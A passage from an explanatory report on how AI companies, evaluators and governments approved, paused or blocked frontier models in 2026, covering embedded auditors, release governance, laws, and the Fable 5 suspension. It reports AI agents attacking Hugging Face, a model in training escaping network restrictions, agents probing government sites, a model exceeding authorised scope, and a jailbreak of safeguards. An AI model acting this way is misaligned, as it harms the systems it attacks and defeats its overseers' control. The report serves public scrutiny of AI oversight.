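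The drawback is that OpenAI must agree to the questions in advance. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article. If a worrying result leads Apollo to another model, it may have to ask permission to examine that model. Apollo can at least list the questions it could not assess.

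OpenAI says it intends to show Transluce in 2027 how test results inform decisions to release models. This could be especially useful because an outsider could then report whether a bad result had ever changed a release, which can't be learned from test scores alone. OpenAI has stated this only as a shared intention, so it could still drop or narrow the plan.

### Talking to employees

Employees may know about problems that nobody has written down. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says staff can point out what reviewers are missing. She complains that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

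OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

This rule could matter more than the length of the list. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and ten of them know about a serious problem. If reviewers interview 20 employees picked at random, the chance that they reach at least one of the ten is about 18%:

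1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Now suppose each of the ten has a 20% chance of approaching the reviewers in confidence. The chance that at least one does so is 89%:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If involving the company cuts each person's willingness to 2%, the chance falls back to 18%. These numbers are also made up, and the calculation assumes employees decide independently, though one firing could frighten all ten. A company could improve on random interviews by choosing staff who know the subject, but it could just as easily choose those least likely to complain.

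When it publishes, Apollo also can't use what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects readers from rumours, but a reviewer may have no independent way to check a private warning about pressure from managers.

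In October, OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

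These statements do not show who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who believe Balesni will be less likely to approach an evaluator, especially one who must then involve the company.

All three later criticised the November agreements. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, wrote on X that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. He thought OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had promised far more, and said nobody had a good answer.

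The researchers are right that the agreements fall short of the promise. Their dispute with OpenAI may affect how they judge its motives, and the company describes these agreements as a first phase. Mowshowitz welcomes them as a first step but agrees that they don't give employee-level access.

### The companies' reasons

Developers fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to their rivals. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the fear has some basis. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture for this reason, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when they are important to the assessment. The METR team embedded at Anthropic also works separately from METR researchers on other projects with the company, and those researchers can't see the team's work.

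Security is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from reviewers, who can work on company devices under binding agreements, as METR and Redwood did. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, because a damaging training record could also contain a trade secret.

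OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. The Frontier Model Forum says the same of tests of frontier models' abilities, which makes it hard to compare different reviewers' results. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots and change the terms as problems appear. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised, since Anthropic had granted broader access a month earlier without standards either.

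Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so they can favour those who ask for less. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report, describes a letter from more than 100 AI researchers asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed minimum terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. If all evaluators insisted on these terms, a developer could not avoid them by choosing a more compliant reviewer. But each evaluator would have to be willing to turn down an invitation, which is hard for a small organisation whose work depends on developers granting it access.

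## Who inside an AI company approves a release, and what has stopped one?

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can tell an AI company that a model looks dangerous, but only people who work for the company or sit on its governing bodies can block its release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published something about who those people are, but much less about what happens when they disagree.

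### OpenAI's advisers and executives

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different departments. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, staff also write a report on its safeguards. This report is close to a safety case because it covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

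The advisory group can recommend deployment or ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks it to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group cannot block a release, because OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. So the executives can overrule their advisers, and the board can overrule the executives, but OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed a case of either. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI gives the public its reasons for deploying a model, but these need not mention a recommendation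 that the executives rejected.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. In it, the company promises to record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The new framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

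### Google DeepMind's councils

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, once a model reaches a capability threshold, Google can make it generally available only after a corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy ties release so directly to approval of a safety case.

It is unclear who would give that verdict. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a related passage on who approves Google's response when a model reaches an "alert threshold". Google lists bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. This wording lets Google choose a different body each time. Google does not appear to have said publicly whether its executives can overrule a council that refuses. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed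 the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could not establish whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy approve risk reports and the plans that depend on them before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see either document. Either executive can presumably refuse, and the policy adopted in February 2026 names nobody who can overrule them. A board can usually replace a chief executive it disagrees with, but that is a drastic way to stop one release.

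The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a decision if an argument about "marginal risk" plays a major role in it. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because a company in a reckless industry could use this argument to justify almost anything. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, so the executives could avoid the vote by concluding that it played a minor one.

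The board can also change the policy itself after consulting the Trust, but it does not need the Trust's consent. One such change produced the February version, which removed Anthropic's best-known promise.

### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic previously committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, with limited exceptions. It now separates the measures it plans to take in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

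Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could greatly accelerate research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
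- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably when a pause would matter most. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

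Its main reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If the careful ones stop, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. We can see what this argument needs by putting invented numbers on it. Suppose four companies each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

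1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%

If one company pauses and the other three carry on as before, the chance falls to

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%

On these numbers, the pause helps unless it makes the other companies more dangerous. The benefit disappears if the risk from each of the other three rises from 3% to about 4%, perhaps because they no longer have the fourth company's safety research. If the company that pauses has a risk of only 1%, a rise from 3% to about 3.3% at each of the others is enough. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much safer it is than its competitors and how much influence over them it would lose by pausing. The policy contains no estimate of either.

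Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The old promise had exceptions. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Otherwise, Anthropic's duty to wait did not depend on its position relative to competitors. Anthropic now judges for itself whether it has a lead, and it loses money if it decides that it does. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before the promise had burdened it much. In Anthropic's defence, changing a commitment openly in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure.

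Even so, Anthropic has since put off pretraining (the first main phase of training) for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. This is some evidence that the company will slow down without a binding promise, though outsiders could not have enforced this delay or any other.

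OpenAI has had its own exception for competition since April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than that developer. Finally, it must announce the change publicly, which makes its conditions stricter than Anthropic's in that respect.

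### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning runs. It is still building towards this ideal, so the early safety cases may fall well short of what a nuclear regulator would accept.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how OpenAI should review a safety case. After the training team writes the case, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and making a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to the senior leaders who hold a veto, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice president. Overseers such as the board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the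 case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should immediately begin pausing every run that depends on the case.

On paper, it is now easier to stop a training run at OpenAI than a release. One senior reviewer's objection is enough to stop a run, whereas the executives can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group unanimously objects. This may be reasonable if the greatest danger comes from models in training, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But a release exposes far more people to the model, and a company can't easily undo any resulting harm.

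Several vetoes are better than one only if the people who hold them judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop an unsafe run 30% of the time. The chance that at least one stops it is about 66% if their judgements are independent, but still 30% if pressure from a shared deadline always leads all three to the same decision.

The dissent report also depends on employees being willing to write a harsh one. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed that autumn, had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the advisory group and the board's safety committee, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that employees were now unclear about the rules. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of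 trust’*). Even if OpenAI is right, dismissing a leader of the programme within about two weeks of publishing the guidelines probably didn't encourage candid dissent.

In November, OpenAI described its safety reviews for internal use and outside release, and accepted that safety cases and its other new measures would slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The admission is encouraging, because a safety case that never delayed anything would probably be a formality. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that a failed safety case stopped a run or release.

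### The stops of 2026

OpenAI itself made four decisions to stop or restrict things in 2026, and no public account appears to identify the person or committee responsible.

| What OpenAI stopped or limited | Trigger | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and doubts about how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was | Two weeks for some training; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra's release began on 3 September |
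| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September | OpenAI's own assessment of the model's abilities | No end date reported | A restricted public version, then GPT-6 Cyber in November |
| Training and evaluation, September | A model in training got round network restrictions | 11 days | Training resumed |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | No end date reported | No known release |

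### August: the training pause

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

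OpenAI needed a new version of its framework partly because the 2025 version might have required it to stop developing a model it had already built. That version has a higher threshold, "Critical", for models that could, for example, attack well-defended computer systems in new ways without human help. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It therefore had to write the standard while a valuable model was awaiting approval.

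OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, and safeguards are hard to specify for abilities that no model yet has. Still, a company in this position will be reluctant to write a standard that its own model fails. It would have been better to settle the standard earlier, or to let someone else approve it.

Employees had raised concerns months before the attack. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously, had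 internal channels for them and had slowed some development.

This is the clearest evidence that internal warnings did not constrain OpenAI before the attack. The two employees had warned about much the same weakness that the company later halted training to fix. We don't know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. We also don't know how many other warnings executives did act on, because newspapers rarely report warnings that lead to a quiet fix.

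### September: limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

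Here a capability threshold seems to have worked as intended. OpenAI assessed the model, concluded that it was too dangerous to release without restrictions, and limited what most customers got. The decision meets the test for a constraint, since a lower rating would probably have led to fewer restrictions. It also sacrificed much less than withholding the model would have, because most customers don't need to break into well-defended systems.

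The restriction may also have been partly a delay. On 5 November, nine weeks after the release began, OpenAI announced a separate product called GPT-6 Cyber, which is listed on its *Safety* page. A separate product can be a sensible way to give defenders strong tools while keeping those tools from criminals, if OpenAI checks its customers carefully.

### September: the second pause

On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days according to IT之家. InfoCom adds that in one of the incidents behind the pause, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both sets of incidents may have contributed.

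This pause came less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run with stronger safeguards. Either those safeguards did not cover the fault or they failed, so OpenAI's judgement in August that it was safe to continue was probably too optimistic. But OpenAI reacted faster this time than after the July attack, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were likely responsible.

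OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It then moved frontier training into environments without live internet access and used its strongest models to look for ways out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, lists new routes to the internet among the models' findings. This is good practice, and a company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to publish these findings. But OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough to resume. If the pause lasted 11 days, training resumed in early October, more than a month before OpenAI signed its agreements with the four outside evaluators.

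### September: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the next version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. In its November account of its safety process, OpenAI also mentioned holding the model back, and it does not appear to have released it since.

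This is the strongest example of approval working, because OpenAI withheld a whole model from the public after a bad test result, before the model had harmed any customer. But the circumstances were unusual. The report came eight days after a model had escaped its network restrictions, while politicians and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product. Executives might well have released the model if the same result had come in the spring, when they were telling worried employees that testing had to keep to the release schedule.

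### How much depends on OpenAI's word

OpenAI's approval process has imposed real constraints, changing the timing of training, the conditions on one release and whether another went ahead. However, the two training pauses came after security failures, and outside review does not appear to have triggered any of the four decisions. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system for part of the summer and found faults, but OpenAI has not said that any restart depended on their findings.

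Some of the record comes from people outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the July attack itself, outside researchers investigated it, and the New York Times saw the employees' messages. But OpenAI is the main source for how long each pause lasted, how much work it stopped, how GPT-6.1 Astra did in its tests and what changed before training resumed. Counts of the incidents also differ. The New York Times counted about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems breached or tried to breach organisations or otherwise misbehaved, while ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who has sued the company, counts 80 that showed a "loss of control". They may be counting different things.

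OpenAI also has a reason to present its pauses favourably. InfoCom reports that the company cited one as a safety decision that had hurt it competitively, and that it had made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The claim is plausible, since 11 days without training its best models must have been expensive. But OpenAI may have needed much of that time to repair its systems anyway, and only the rest would count as a sacrifice for safety.

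OpenAI could make these claims easier to believe by publishing, with technical details removed, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended before each major release and whether the executives agreed. The public would want to know if the group had objected to GPT-6 Astra and the executives had overruled it. If the group had recommended shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and the executives had listened, OpenAI would have much better evidence that its process works.

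Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards that would require every company to show that its safeguards are adequate when its models are about to pass a set level of ability. A company that paused would then be less likely to lose ground to one that didn't. Altman and Brockman left open how the standards would be enforced and what part governments would play.

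## Does any law require a safety case to be approved before deployment?

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires a developer to get its safety case approved before releasing a frontier model. China comes closest, because companies there need official clearance to offer a chatbot to the public, though the government's tests mostly concern what the chatbot writes. Makers of driverless cars need permission in several countries, and to get it they must argue that their systems are safe.

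A law can require a developer to publish a document, send it to an authority, let an outsider examine it, or wait for permission before release. Each requirement is stronger than the one before, and only the last gives someone outside the company a veto.

| Regime | What is due before release | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published report on the model's risks | Nobody |
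| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety documents, as in California | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A model report sent to the EU's AI Office, usually after outside evaluation | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later |
| White House Accord | Nothing tied to a release; companies promise to hire outside auditors | Nobody |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Nobody |
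| China's rules for generative AI | A safety assessment and a filing | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Clinical software in England | A clinical safety case | The hospital or practice that would use the software |
| Driverless cars (UN rules, California, Britain) | Safety evidence and an application | A vehicle authority or minister |

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the day it releases a new model, such a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer may report that it used no outside evaluators,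 and no official has to read this summary before the model is released.

Legislators in California and New York first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act, passed by the legislature in 2025, contained a similar ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's. Neither ban would have required approval before release. Developers would have decided for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, though a court might have disagreed after the harm was done.

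The EU requires more. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, so notice can be due before training ends. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce any "systemic" risks. Under the Code of Practice, it documents this work in a model report. The report is effectively a safety case, since it has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

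The developer must send the AI Office this report by the time of release. If it is working on the report in good faith, it can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 working days later, so a model could be in use across Europe for three weeks before any official sees the complete argument for its safety. The AI Office does not have to approve either version.

Developers who follow the Code must also let independent outside evaluators assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and failed to appoint any. The second exception is reasonable because there are few qualified evaluators. But a developer that offers evaluators little time and poor access is also more likely to fail to appoint any.

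A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those requirements whether or not a company has signed. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require stronger safeguards, impose fines, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers may make developers more careful before a release, because a recall would hurt them far more than a delay, but they are of little use once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model.

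### China's filing system

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to assess the safety of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and file it with the authorities before offering it to the public. In practice this works as a permit, although the law calls it a filing. A company submits its own assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there test the model and pass the file to the national office, which makes the final decision. By the end of March 2025, the national office had listed 346 approved services.

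A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, tells companies what to test. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. These are its main pass marks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
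| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last pass mark is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a company could pass by building a model that refuses almost everything.

Unlike most Western developers, a Chinese company does not choose its own objectives, and it knows in advance what result it needs. But the pass marks suit embarrassing answers much better than catastrophic ones. A model that wrongly answers one forbidden question in 20 would just pass. Someone who asked it 14 such questions would have an even chance of getting at least one answer, if the model's errors are independent:

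1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

That may be tolerable when the answer is an insult but not when it is a recipe for a pathogen. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that works against the company operating it, so a model could pass every test and still be able to do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Chinese officials do reject models. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what might be wrong, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. So the Chinese system does constrain what companies deploy, though a company whose model is rejected may have to guess what the regulator wants.

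### The voluntary review in Washington

The US government asks for early access to some models but does not require it. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, and less than two weeks later he signed a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Tom's Hardware reported that the earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while the final order gives it up to 30.

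Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the review would work as follows:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result makes something a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
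3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that people who run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The order includes no step at which the government approves or refuses the release, and it states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory system of licences or preclearance. The agencies' test covers only cyber abilities, so a model whose main danger is helping someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for review.

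WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that the order sets the government no deadlines for responding, and that developers have little chance to contest a designation based on classified evidence. A company can still withdraw, but that may be hard if it also sells to the government.

Officials met the large developers at the White House on 4 August to settle how the framework would work, and kept the result private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need to read it as they write laws on the same subject. Even if the tests stay secret, the government could publish who makes the decisions, how long they have to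 decide and what a company can do if it disagrees.

Some members of Congress want a legal duty instead. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have barred companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Companies would have had to give the programme whatever information it needed, but would not have had to pass the tests. In September 2026 opponents in the Senate blocked another bill, which would have made reviews mandatory.

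### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they could break into technical systems in unintended ways.
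- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of findings and ensures that the company deals with them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The signatories did not set out what would make an auditor independent, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The board committee does not have to hold back a model after a bad audit. The Accord does say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

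The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December it met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
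| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. A good auditor could use that time to influence the standards, but a company could pick an auditor who is unlikely to ask for strict ones. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying Semafor, reports that the signatories had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), so the industry's body will help write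 the standards that auditors apply to its members.

Still, two months after signing a one-page document, the companies had accepted dates that journalists and members of Congress can check. If a signatory has no auditor in January, everyone will be able to see that it broke its promise. But a company could keep every promise in the Accord and still release a model that its auditor thinks is dangerous.

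### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026, but by 12 June neither was available to anyone. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work.

Anthropic switched the models off itself, in response to a US Commerce Department directive. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports a source's claim that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everybody, as it explained in its *Statement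 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A cybersecurity finding apparently prompted the letter, although Gizmodo reported that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic said the government had never told the company of a national security threat before the letter arrived. Both accounts could be true if officials raised the jailbreak but did not describe it as a national security threat.

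#### The legal authority

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security says this power is not new but the breadth of the order was unprecedented. According to Lawfare, the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, partly because the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

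The other reason is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers, but not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its source code. In 2016 the department explained that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

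The government could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a huge number of its answers. However, engineers can also sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national as an export. The government's argument is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly.

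A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may not rule on the question for some time.

Trump signed the executive order disclaiming mandatory licences only ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order and the letter are legally compatible, because the disclaimer covers only powers under that part of the order and does not affect export law. But a developer could follow the voluntary process in full and still suddenly lose the ability to offer its model.

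#### What changed before Fable 5 returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

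The suspension constrained the deployment, since it took a model away from its users for 18 days and changed the conditions of its return, but it is less clear whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic tested several weaker models and says they could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also says every model it tried, including a small one, could write the single piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If that is right, the government blocked something that attackers could already get elsewhere, and the new filter now wrongly interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but other researchers can check much of it because Anthropic names the models.

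A 99% block rate is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Anthropic responds that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

No safety case played a visible part in the suspension or the return. Officials reacted to one jailbreak, and Anthropic had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to propose a standard that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low for added ability if weaker models can do the same.

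The US government also placed a milder restriction on OpenAI that month. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). After the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

### Driverless cars and clinical software

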